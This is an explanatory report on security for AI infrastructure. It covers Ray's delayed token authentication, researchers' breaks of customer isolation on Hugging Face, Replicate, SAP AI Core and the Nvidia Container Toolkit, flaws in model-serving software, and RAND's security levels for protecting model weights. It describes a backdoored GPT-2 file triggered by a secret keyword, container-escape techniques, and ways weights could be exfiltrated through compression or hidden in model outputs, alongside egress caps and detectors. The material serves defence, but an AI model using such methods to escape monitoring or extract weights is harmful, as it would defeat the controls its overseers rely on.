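Version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, also added the authentication that Anyscale had promised two years earlier. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, called it "a missing layer" in Ray's security and noted that Anyscale already used similar protection in its own commercial services. The feature was off by default, although the announcement said it would ship as an "opt-out".

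VulnCheck, a company that registers vulnerabilities, filed this default as a new flaw on the day of the release. The catalogue's managers rejected the filing six days later, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), because it conflicted with the 2023 entry and was not a valid vulnerability under "the vendor's product security model", the vendor's description of safe use. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* still labels the 2023 entry "disputed", but now notes that users of newer versions can choose token authentication.

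On 17 August 2026 CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, added the browser flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. CISA gave federal civilian agencies until 20 August to fix it. That is one of the shortest deadlines it sets, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch after a flaw in the Ray AI*. A fixed version of Ray had been available for almost nine months. CISA did not say who was exploiting the flaw or how, and it listed any link to ransomware as unknown.

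Two days after the listing, Saglam called it accurate and told users of older versions to upgrade. Tokens were still optional, but Anyscale was "actively working toward" making them the default. Saglam described isolation and authentication as complementary, whereas the company's view in 2023 was that a login might give users false confidence.

Ray has since made part of this change. Version 2.59.0 came out on 2 October 2026, according to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *ray*. It turns tokens on by default for local clusters, so Ray creates a token itself when a script starts it on a single machine. But if an operator starts a head node by hand without first creating a token, Ray shows a warning and the cluster still runs without authentication, according to Ray's documentation.

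Version 2.61 is to extend the default to every cluster. According to Ray's development documentation, a head node without a token will not start, and a machine with the wrong token will fail to connect instead of falling back to an open connection. At the end of November 2026, the newest release on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages, was 2.60.1. Three years after Anyscale's promise, a multi-machine cluster could still run without a login unless its operator set one up.

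Upgrades will take time as well. In pepy.tech's quarterly figures from October, eight versions from 2.53.0 to 2.58.0 made up more than half of Ray's downloads. All eight contain the main fix for the browser flaw but leave token authentication off by default. The shares are only a rough guide to what people run, because version 2.59.0 was too new to show up much and automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

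### What isolation and authentication each stop

Anyscale was right that Ray has to run arbitrary code, and a properly closed network would have kept out both ShadowRay campaigns. But the evidence favours the researchers' view that Ray should require authentication by default. Thousands of dashboards were exposed to the internet despite written warnings, and the second campaign used the same opening that Oligo had publicised more than a year and a half earlier. The browser attack showed that even careful operators could not fully trust their internal networks.

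Its fear of false confidence was reasonable, but nobody has shown that a login would have led users to protect their networks less, and many weren't protecting them anyway. The work involved in the change is a better argument for the delay. Every node, every user's machine and every monitoring tool that collects data from the cluster needs the same token, which is a nuisance on a large system. Some operators will turn tokens off, as some Kubeflow users undid that program's safe setting, but they will have to make that choice themselves.

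Isolation and tokens stop different attacks:

| Attack | Isolated network | Token |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger finds the dashboard by scanning the internet | Stops it | Stops it |
| A web page submits a job through a developer's browser | Does not stop it | Stops it |
| An intruder on another machine in the network submits a job | Does not stop it | Stops it, unless the intruder finds the token |
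| Someone copies the token from unencrypted traffic | Stops outsiders | Does not stop it |
| A thief steals a researcher's token | Stops it if the thief cannot enter the network | Does not stop it |
| A researcher's own job contains a malicious library | Does not stop it, but can limit where the job sends data | Does not stop it |

Ray's tokens are fairly crude. By default, Ray stores them unencrypted in a file in the user's home directory, and it sends them unencrypted unless the operator adds protection. They don't expire. All users of a cluster share one token, so anyone who steals it from a laptop can do whatever the most trusted researcher can until the operator restarts the cluster with a new token. Bishop Fox's complaint that nobody could grant a colleague read-only access still applies. Some commercial platforms provide stronger controls. Red Hat's OpenShift AI, for example, applies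 network isolation, authentication and per-user access control to Ray clusters by default.

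## Breaking the separation between customers on shared AI platforms, 2024 to 2026

Anyscale drew Ray's security boundary around the whole cluster and trusted everyone inside it. A company that rents out AI chips can't do that, because its customers are strangers to one another and many of them run their own code. An attacker can get onto such a platform by signing up for an account, without having to find an open console.

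### How one machine serves many customers

A customer typically uploads a model or a complete container, and the orchestrator starts it on a node with a free chip, where other customers' containers may already be running. Requests from all of them often pass through the same queue, and the platform keeps their container images in the same registry. Sharing saves a lot of money because many models sit idle for most of the day.

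Containers on a node share its kernel. Each virtual machine has its own, and an intruder who takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines and keeps them apart. Micro-virtual machines are a stripped-down kind that starts in a fraction of a second. Google's gVisor is a compromise that gives a container a substitute kernel, which handles most of a program's requests before they reach the node's kernel.

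Network rules limit which internal services a customer's container can contact. Operators can also partition many of Nvidia's data-centre chips into up to seven parts, each with its own memory and processing units, so that several small models can share a chip safely. Partitioning does not protect the kernel, the network or the platform's keys, which researchers have used to break the separation between customers.

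### Three platforms, tested by their own customers

In early 2024, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz examined three AI platforms with an ordinary user's access. One was Hugging Face, whose Inference API lets people try out models on the company's machines. Wiz altered the Pickle file of GPT-2, a language model, so that loading the model ran Wiz's code. Hugging Face scanned Pickle files and labelled the dangerous ones, but it ran them anyway because many users depended on the format. The altered model answered ordinary questions normally but executed commands when a prompt contained a secret keyword.

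At this point Wiz controlled only its own container. But the container could contact the cloud's metadata service and obtain the node's identity, which let Wiz list all the pods in the cluster and read stored keys. Wiz wrote that it could have reached other customers' private models, though it published evidence only of the keys. It recommended a setting that stops the metadata service's replies from reaching containers.

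Wiz also found a weakness in Hugging Face Spaces, where users host small AI applications. The applications ran in well-isolated containers, but Hugging Face built them in a different environment with access to a shared image registry. Any build could overwrite any image in the registry, so an attacker could have replaced other customers' applications with altered ones. Registries inside a private network often require no login, and Wiz advised adding one.

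Hugging Face, which suffered a real intrusion in July 2026, said it had fixed all the issues and strengthened the separation around the areas where models run. It had recently become a Wiz customer, so the companies' praise for each other deserves some caution. Hugging Face considered banning Pickle files but chose to keep scanning and labelling them while promoting Safetensors as the safer format. It complained that large technology and security firms had done little to solve the problem.

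The second platform, Replicate, asks customers to upload a whole container, so Wiz could run code there without hiding it in a model file. The container had no Kubernetes account and no special rights over the node. But according to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, it shared its network with a neighbouring container that had an open, unencrypted connection to a central queue. Wiz didn't know the queue's password, but it could insert commands into that connection, which was already authenticated.

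The queue held requests from many customers, including their prompts and the addresses to notify about results. Wiz tested the attack on a request from a second account it owned. It received both the prompt and the model's output, and could change the output. An attacker could have done the same to another customer's request without tampering with the model, and the customer would have had little reason to suspect the answer.

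Replicate explained the flaw in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke. The neighbouring container was the "director", a trusted program that passed instructions to the model so that the model never needed access to Replicate's systems. The engineers knew that the director's traffic should be encrypted, but thought network isolation gave them time to do it. They had missed that the two containers shared a network. On 2 February 2024, less than 24 hours after Wiz suggested it, they removed the model containers' ability to read and inject raw network traffic. On 20 February they encrypted all internal traffic from the models' pods. They found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw.

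AI Core, a service from the German business-software company SAP, trains and runs models for businesses, and it runs customers' code by design. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes a proxy beside each container that blocked access to SAP's internal network. SAP didn't let containers run as administrator, but it did let them run under the proxy's user identity. The blocking rules exempted traffic from that identity, so an attacker who used it could bypass the block.

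Wiz then found that several services on the internal network required no login. A log server exposed cloud keys, and six file stores held code and training data in folders sorted by customer. The most serious failure was in an old version of Helm, a tool for installing software on Kubernetes. Its server accepted installation requests from anyone who could connect to it, and Wiz used it to gain administrator rights over the entire cluster.

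These rights also exposed keys that customers had given AI Core so it could fetch their data from Amazon and other services. Wiz demonstrated this with the keys in its own account. A thief could have used other customers' keys to enter systems that SAP didn't run. SAP fixed the first flaw on 16 February 2024, and 12 days later Wiz reported two ways around the fix. SAP finished the repairs on 15 May, almost four months after the original report.

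Wiz sells cloud security and so has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, but Hugging Face and Replicate confirmed the faults, and SAP acknowledged and fixed the ones in its service. Each case involved a malicious upload to a platform that expected customers to run their own code, and in each an internal service accepted requests based on where they came from. Wiz argued that stronger protection on SAP's internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident. Bishop Fox and Oligo had made a similar argument against relying on Ray's network boundary.

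### The tool that connects containers to chips

A container can't normally access the node's hardware. For it to use a GPU, a program outside the container has to give it access to the chip and to driver libraries that match the node's own driver. On machines with Nvidia chips, that program is usually the Nvidia Container Toolkit. It runs on the host with high privileges while the container is starting, before many of the usual restrictions take effect. It also handles files from the customer's image, so an attacker can use those files to supply it with malicious input.

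In September 2024 Wiz disclosed CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit that let a malicious image escape its container and take over the node. Wiz estimated that it affected over 35% of cloud environments. The toolkit checked that a list of file paths stayed inside the container, then mounted the files one at a time. A crafted image could use an early mount to change where a later path led after the toolkit had approved it. This could expose the node's whole file system inside the customer's container. The attacker could only read the files, but they included a socket for sending commands to the program that starts containers, which the attacker could use to start a container with full privileges.

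Many providers had the same flaw because they used the same toolkit. Wiz (2024) reported that it affected Amazon's Kubernetes service and Bottlerocket, Amazon's operating system for containers. Amazon released updated versions of both. Wiz later reported that on some platforms the flaw allowed an attacker to take over a whole cluster shared by several customers. The attack also worked against gVisor, whose substitute kernel offers little protection when a privileged program on the host attaches the wrong files. On some systems, the last step of the attack needed changes to work against gVisor.

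*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes how Wiz used the flaw on two platforms. At Replicate, Wiz escaped to the node, found a password and used it to get back into the central queue. Replicate's earlier repairs had closed one route to the queue, but it still held many customers' requests. At DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, the node held Kubernetes credentials that could be used to list more than 700 nodes and to access customers' models, source code and secrets. Giving each customer a separate machine would not have contained that attack, because the credentials on one machine worked for the others.

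Nvidia's first fix was incomplete. The company closed the remaining hole, CVE-2025-23359, in version 1.17.4 of the toolkit, and Wiz withheld the technical details until then. Soon afterwards, Wiz found an unrelated flaw with much the same result. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that this flaw, CVE-2025-23266, arose because a privileged setup program accepted environment settings from the customer's image. One such setting can make a program load extra code before it starts, so an attacker could put code in the image and have the setup program run it on the host with administrator rights. Wiz needed only a three-line recipe to build such an image.

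Nvidia received the report in May 2025 and announced a fix in July. Machines with no internet connection could still be at risk because the attack arrived inside a container image. CDI, a newer method for attaching the chips, avoided the code behind the 2024 flaw, but in toolkit versions before 1.17.5 it was the only method exposed to the 2025 flaw.

Another race between checking and using a file became public in 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 as affected and 1.19.1 as fixed. Amazon issued its own notice for Amazon Linux on 20 July (AWS, *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297*, 2026). One fix to a shared component can serve everyone, but each provider still has to install it, and customers usually can't tell whether their provider has done so.

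### Flaws in the software that answers requests

Exploiting the toolkit flaws requires the ability to supply a container, but serving software can be open to attackers with far less access, including anyone who can send it a request. Nvidia's Triton, a widely used program for serving models, divides some of its work between two processes that exchange data through a block of shared memory. The block's safety depended on outsiders not knowing its long, random name.

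Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* reported in August 2025 that a very large request could make the Triton server return an error message containing the name of a shared memory block reserved for its internal use. Triton also let clients name a block of shared memory for their own data, to avoid sending it over the network, but didn't check whether the block belonged to the client. An attacker who supplied the leaked name could read and alter the server's private memory, and from there potentially take control of the server. The attacker could then steal models, intercept data or manipulate answers. Nvidia fixed the flaws in version 25.07, nearly three months after Wiz reported them.

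In 2024 Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack used Pickle to unpack messages received through ZeroMQ, a library for sending data between programs. Pickle can run code contained in the data it unpacks, so anyone able to send the server a message could take it over. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* describes nearly the same flaw in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server, and traces its spread through reused code. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

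Copying the code spread its assumption that only trusted machines could connect. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some apparently on working AI servers, but did not establish how many accepted Pickle data.

The projects fixed the flaw in different ways. Meta switched to JSON, a text format that carries data but not executable code, and Modular switched to msgpack, a compact data format. vLLM changed its default to a newer engine that lacks the flaw. Nvidia added a check that each message's sender holds the right secret key. This blocks outsiders, but a compromised machine that holds the key could presumably still send harmful messages. Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable when Oligo published its findings, and SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

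SGLang had more flaws of this kind in 2026. In March CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, described two more cases of unsafe Pickle loading, which version 0.5.10 fixed. In May CERT/CC reported three further flaws, including the same mistake in another message channel, and got no response from the maintainers. On 30 July it published six more, again without a patch. If the operator had set no access keys, one of these let a stranger copy all of a model's weights without running code on the server. The attack misused a feature that sends weights between machines. The maintainers had begun replacing Pickle with msgpack, but Pickle was still on by default.

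Much other serving software had similar faults that year. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* described a vLLM flaw that let attackers run commands on the server through a malicious video link. LMDeploy, another serving program, would fetch images from internal addresses at a user's request, and attackers began exploiting this less than 13 hours after its disclosure, according to The Hacker News (2026). A provider that tests updates for a week before installing them would have installed the fix days after the attacks began.

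LMCache, which stores intermediate results for language models, had a flaw that let strangers run code through its internal message channel. *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported in October that no fix existed. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), an entry dated 16 October, lists only versions before 0.5.6 as affected, so 0.5.6 probably contains a fix. In late November, llama.cpp fixed a flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 in the optional component that spreads a model over several machines. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) attributes it to a missing memory check. Requiring a login on the channel would have kept strangers from reaching the llama.cpp flaw, but replacing Pickle would not have prevented it.

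### What each defence stops

Safe weight formats take the least effort to adopt of any defence, but it is easy to overestimate how much they protect. Safetensors would have blocked Wiz's way into Hugging Face's Inference API, but it would not have protected Replicate or SAP, which let customers run code anyway. Other parts of a model's package can also be dangerous. The Hacker News (2026) described an SGLang flaw in which the attack code was in the chat template, the text pattern that arranges a conversation for the model, so the weights themselves could be harmless. A server that accepts a safe format may also fall back to Pickle when it receives an older file, as in one of the SGLang flaws from July 2026.

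Virtual machines protect better against the toolkit flaws if each customer's copy of the toolkit runs inside that customer's own virtual machine. An attacker who escapes from the container is then still inside a virtual machine that no other customer uses. Wiz recommends at least one barrier of this strength and warns against relying on containers alone. Ben-Sasson and Riancho also recommend gVisor, which is a reasonable protection against kernel flaws, although it did not stop the 2024 toolkit flaw.

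| Defence | What it would have stopped | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe weight formats | The altered GPT-2 file at Hugging Face | Customers' own code, chat templates and flaws in the server | Converting old models |
| Partitioned chips | One customer using another's share of chip memory | Container escapes and stolen keys | Fixed portions that may not fit a model |
| Micro-virtual machine for each customer | Toolkit escapes reaching other customers on the node | Shared queues, registries and internal services | Some memory, start-up time and engineering |
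| One tenant per machine | Attacks on neighbours on the same node | Credentials that work on other machines | Idle chips when a customer needs only a few |
| Separate networks and keys | Most of the spread at SAP and the shared-registry attack at Hugging Face | Escapes to neighbours on the same node | Engineering work and more keys to manage |

Separate networks and keys look like the best value. Separate networks let a customer's container contact only the services it needs, and separate keys make a key found on one node useless on another. These measures would have left Wiz with much less to find, though they would not have stopped it from running code on any of the platforms. Hardware encryption can add protection against the host itself, at further cost.

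### Whether isolation wastes chips

Providers can reasonably object to giving each customer a whole machine, because AI chips are too expensive to leave idle. If a customer needs one chip and the provider reserves an eight-chip machine, seven chips sit idle. One tenant per machine therefore suits large customers who can fill the machine, or those whose models are valuable enough to justify the expense.

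The objection is much weaker against virtual machines, because the provider can assign individual chips to them. Eight customers can share a computer, each with a one-chip virtual machine, without the barrier leaving any chip idle. Amazon's old V100 prices per chip were the same for one-chip and eight-chip virtual machines, which suggests that dividing a computer this way costs little. Prices are only indirect evidence of costs, but they would probably have reflected a large loss. The provider must also clear each chip and check its firmware before the next customer gets it.

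Rarely used models are the hardest case. Suppose a site offers 1,000 models, each of which needs one chip for 1% of the day. Giving each model its own chip would take 1,000 chips, while sharing could in principle reduce that to about ten, plus spares for busy periods. Providers are unlikely to give up a saving that large for the sake of free previews.

Models can take turns on a chip without sharing an operating system kernel. The platform can start a fresh micro-virtual machine for each model, load the weights, answer the waiting requests and then delete the machine. The chip sits idle while the weights load, but this already happens on platforms that swap models. Using a fresh machine each time adds the time to start it and clear the chip. Very small models that run side by side can use hardware partitions, though part of the chip goes unused if a model doesn't fill its partition.

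Many of the repairs required no additional chips. Replicate removed a network privilege in a day, and SAP needed to add logins to its internal services. Encryption and stricter network rules use some processor time, but they mainly take up engineers' attention, which fast-growing platforms are also short of.

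## Security levels against the theft of model weights, 2024 to 2026

Up to 2022, defenders of AI clusters worried mainly about stolen computing time. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) dealt only with the theft of models. It set out who might steal a model, how, and what it would take to stop them. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are now a common scale for discussing the subject.

### Why weights are a special target

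A model's weights are the result of all the developer's spending on chips, data and research. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays only to run the model, which costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), according to RAND. The thief also needs the architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

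Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight* that a stolen copy of a model runs outside the developer's monitoring, and that a thief can also remove its safety training. The developer cannot recall the copy the way it could cancel a stolen password. RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had already leaked permanently, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

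A terabyte of weights fits on a portable drive, but it is much larger than a password or a design document, so sending it takes longer and is easier to notice. This is partly why RAND concentrated on weights. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture and can remember it, whereas few people need to read the full weights.

### Five kinds of attacker and five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national-security officials, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, breaking the access-control system, and going around it, for example through a forgotten copy with weaker protection. The other five cover attacks specific to AI; eavesdropping and entry into isolated networks; physical break-ins; compromised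 suppliers; and bribing, coercing or planting staff. RAND's real-world examples include the takeovers of Tesla's console and of Ray clusters.

The experts also estimated how likely each method was to work for five classes of attacker. They gave bribery up to a 20% chance of success for amateurs, 60 to 80% for a criminal syndicate, and more than 80% for the most capable states. These estimates are rounded opinions and assume a victim with only basic defences.

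Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below it:

| Level | Intended adversary | Adversary's rough resources | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access control, logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security tests |
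| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Few copies, narrow interfaces, two-person approval, insider programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, help from a state | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
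| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, access built up over decades | Completely isolated network, armed guards, nobody alone with the system |

RAND says an SL4 system can "likely thwart" the attackers it is designed to stop, but only that someone could plausibly claim this of an SL5 system. The higher levels also require several independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

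RAND offered the levels as a rough guide, not a standard that a company could pass. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about state attackers. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. There is little public evidence for either view, because most state attacks that RAND's national-security interviewees knew of had never become public. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about what would work.

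### Limiting copies and access

Every copy of the weights needs guarding. At SL2, the organisation tracks copies across its network. From SL3, it keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers cannot make copies. Any new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Training normally produces many more copies. Lablup's cluster, for example, saved hundreds of checkpoints to shared storage, each with a full set of weights. A run that often fails needs recent checkpoints, but keeping old ones only gives a thief more copies to find.

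At SL3, even authorised researchers have no direct way to read the weights. RAND suggested three ways for them to work. They can use a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer. They can run any code they like on a server that limits how much data comes out. Or they can work freely on an isolated computer, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. The functions need careful review because somebody could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling one that returns a single weight. Popular tools for debugging and for studying how models work internally meet none of these conditions because they give full access to the weights.

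RAND suggested maximums of 100 people with output-limited access, 50 with access to an isolated network and 20 who can make copies. Some of its experts insisted on a total in the low tens, while others thought a limit that low was unnecessary or unworkable.

At least two people must approve every change to the code around the weights, so a thief with one employee's login cannot rewrite an interface to release more data. The rule fails if the system lets anyone force a change through without approval. A thief with two logins could also propose and approve a change overnight, so SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours for other people to object.

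At SL1, the developer must encrypt stored weights. At SL3, it must keep them on machines it shares with no other organisation, which rules out shared nodes like those on the platforms Wiz broke into. At SL4, requests reach the weights only through simple, single-purpose hardware that cannot run arbitrary code, and confidential computing protects the weights in use. For SL5, RAND proposed a sealed module that would hold the weights and answer requests but have no function for releasing them. The organisations that vouch for websites' identities protect their most sensitive keys in a similar way, but RAND knew of no such module for AI models.

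Insiders are harder to stop because their access is legitimate. SL3 includes background checks for all employees, repeated screening of those with access to the weights, and training in reporting suspicious behaviour. RAND cited a US Defense Department study of convicted insiders in which people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. Reporting is therefore worthwhile, but in most cases apparently nobody noticed a warning. SL4 uses checks modelled on those for people who work with US nuclear weapons. At SL5 nobody may use the system without another trusted person present.

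### The arithmetic of an egress limit

Most of these measures try to keep a thief away from the weights. An egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave in a given time, can still work after an intruder has taken over every server. Ryan Greenblatt argued for this approach in 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Weights are very large files and a cap is relatively simple to enforce, so a developer might be able to prevent their theft while still serving customers.

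A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 8 trillion bits. Copying it out takes about 2.2 hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second. At the slower speed, defenders would have three months to notice the theft and cut the connection.

RAND's suggested caps are much tighter. In one SL3 example, a server for researchers can send out at most 400 KB an hour, so stealing this model through it would take about 285 years. At SL4, all connections together may carry about 5% of the weights' size per year, which is 50 GB for this model, so the theft would take about 20 years. The cap has to be in the hardware, such as a slow cable, because an intruder who controls the software could remove a software limit.

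At SL5, no more than 50 GB a month may leave the isolated network in any form, including discs and paper. For a one-terabyte model, this limit is looser than the one at SL4 and would allow a theft in 20 months, but several people must review whatever leaves.

### Compression, customers and hard drives

A thief can make use of a compressed copy of a model's weights. RAND noted that models still work reasonably well with only four bits per weight, and advised defenders to plan for a file at least ten times smaller than the one in memory. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) concluded that a thief could shrink the weights 16 to 100 times, which would cut the time for a theft from months to days. Developers usually compress a model so that it still runs quickly, but a thief can accept a copy that is expensive to repair and retrain it afterwards.

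Their ratios start from 16 bits per weight, so the gain over the one-byte file above is half as large:

| Form of a trillion weights | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits each | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| 8 bits each | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| 4 bits each | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| Compressed 16 times | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 12 days |
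| Compressed 100 times | 20 GB | 3 minutes | 2 days |

Shorter thefts are also harder to detect. If defenders have a 1% chance of noticing a theft each day, a thief who needs 93 days has a 39% chance of finishing unnoticed. The chance rises to 89% for a thief who needs 12 days and 98% for one who needs two.

RAND's tenfold allowance covers the 16-fold compression but not the 100-fold one. Under the SL4 cap, thieves could extract a 20 GB copy in about five months instead of 20 years. Brown and colleagues mainly tested models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and the most extreme ratios are projections. A cautious defender should plan for those ratios without assuming that thieves can already achieve them. Brown and colleagues also tested defences and favoured forensic watermarks, hidden marks that show where a stolen model came from. These are inexpensive, but they help only after the theft.

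Customers are a bigger obstacle to limiting outgoing data, because a company that sells a model's answers has to send them out. The post *text compression can help secure model weights* estimated that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of a leading model. Sending that much takes an average of 93 megabits per second. If outgoing data were capped at that rate, a thief who took over the whole connection could copy out the model in about a day.

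The estimate is rough, and a company can divide its traffic among several data centres, each with its own cap. One reader of the post objected that somebody would notice if every customer's request failed for 24 hours. A careful thief could therefore use only the spare capacity kept for busy periods.

Defenders can use compression too. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues used a language model to predict each next word of an answer. A predictable word needs few bits, and a receiver with the same model can reconstruct the text exactly. With add-ons trained for particular topics, this reduced chatbot answers to about 9% of their original size. A service that sends a terabyte a day could then lower its daily cap to about 90 GB, and the one-terabyte file would take 11 days to steal. But the thief's 125 GB copy would still take only a day and a half, and the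 20 GB copy about five hours.

The same researchers tried a more drastic method. A small model outside the protected area drafts an answer, and a large model inside replies to ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits leave the area for each answer. This closed 23 to 72% of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones. The method is too unreliable for a commercial service, but it might suit a laboratory's most dangerous model.

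A thief could also open customer accounts and hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would have produced each token, which limits how much hidden data could get through. The check could reduce the worst case to about 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, making theft through answers about 200 times slower, with a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.01%. It does not protect other channels, such as system logs.

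Karvonen (2024) notes in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* that weights must leave a data centre either over the network or physically. Limits on outgoing network traffic do not stop someone from carrying out a hard drive, and carrying a terabyte through a door in one minute is equivalent to a connection of 133 gigabits per second. The limits therefore depend on guards, locks and device searches to prevent physical theft. They also interfere with legitimate copying, because a developer who wants the model in a second data centre has to raise the limit or send a drive.

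These tests suggest that an egress limit is a very strong defense for a research system that sends out little data. For a busy public service, it mostly delays theft, perhaps by hours or days, and only helps if somebody is ready to respond.

### Which levels laboratories have reached

Laboratories have published little about their security. In May 2025, Anthropic described measures to protect its weights against non-state attackers, including egress limits, two-party authorisation and controls on which software employees' devices may run. These measures resemble parts of SL3 and SL4, but Anthropic uses its own scale and did not claim a RAND level.

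Outside estimates are informal. In the same month, Thiergart, who co-leads a group developing SL5, gave her own assessment that most leading laboratories seemed to be finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, a few might have begun on SL4, and some were much further behind. This is probably the best public estimate, because her work brings her into contact with the laboratories' security staff, but it is now a year and a half old.

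*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* disputed Anthropic's statement. Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and the piece argued that this must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Cloud companies' staff can have physical access to the machines that hold a customer's weights. Someone at Anthropic replied that their impression was that the company was well protected even against such people, but outsiders cannot settle the matter without an inspection.

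An incident in April 2026 gives some indirect evidence about the security of model weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors used a flaw to obtain an access key and ran Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and reported that nobody had taken any weights. The contractors could misuse the models without taking the weights, which may have been well protected throughout.

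No public evidence shows that any laboratory has reached SL5. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND called SL5 "currently not possible". According to a later commentary, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, no company was on track to withstand attacks by states by the time AI greatly speeds up AI research.

### Work on SL5

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants laboratories to be able to adopt SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports more than 50 participants from laboratories, chip suppliers, data centres and national security, and the Task Force's technical group later grew to about 100. In March 2026 the Task Force published a first draft of the standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

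In the draft, a laboratory does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. The weights stay there in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Enclaves run only software that the laboratory has tested and signed, and a hardware cap limits how much data can leave. Researchers can work elsewhere on the isolated network and send requests to the enclaves. An enclave could use less of the cap by discarding the model's long working notes and releasing only its conclusions. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and the draft requires other controls where they are not.

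Staff may enter the most sensitive areas only in pairs. Connections between buildings pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Enclaves may not connect directly to each other, and any transfer above the cap must go on encrypted drives. Training one model across several sites might therefore become impossible or require daily deliveries of drives.

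Several parts of SL5 are still missing. Current chips don't meet the draft's requirements, and manufacturers need years to add features. Private companies may be unable to vet their staff thoroughly enough without government help. Outside data has to enter the network, and nobody can yet reliably detect material that a skilled attacker has designed to corrupt a model. The team is working with laboratories to build mock SL5 data centres, according to *Guy*, a researcher's profile published by MATS. The draft's goal is for laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, while the Institute for Security and Technology's page *Lisa Thiergart* gives one to three months.

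### Know-how is harder to protect than a file

A competitor can also steal the methods behind a model. In July 2026 RAND published a second report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), on the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. It lists 44 attack vectors and adds five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. To protect its methods, a laboratory must first protect its weights to a suitable level, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods.

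Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some of the most valuable ideas are very short. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through a conversation at a party. An egress limit would not protect ideas this short, because a 2 KB description of a training method would take only 18 seconds to send under RAND's cap of 400 KB an hour.

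Know-how is exposed to a wider range of attackers than model weights are. In 2024, RAND's experts thought amateurs had little chance of bribing anyone to get at a model's weights. For know-how, participants rated human and organisational weaknesses as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, because an employee may say too much at a conference. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

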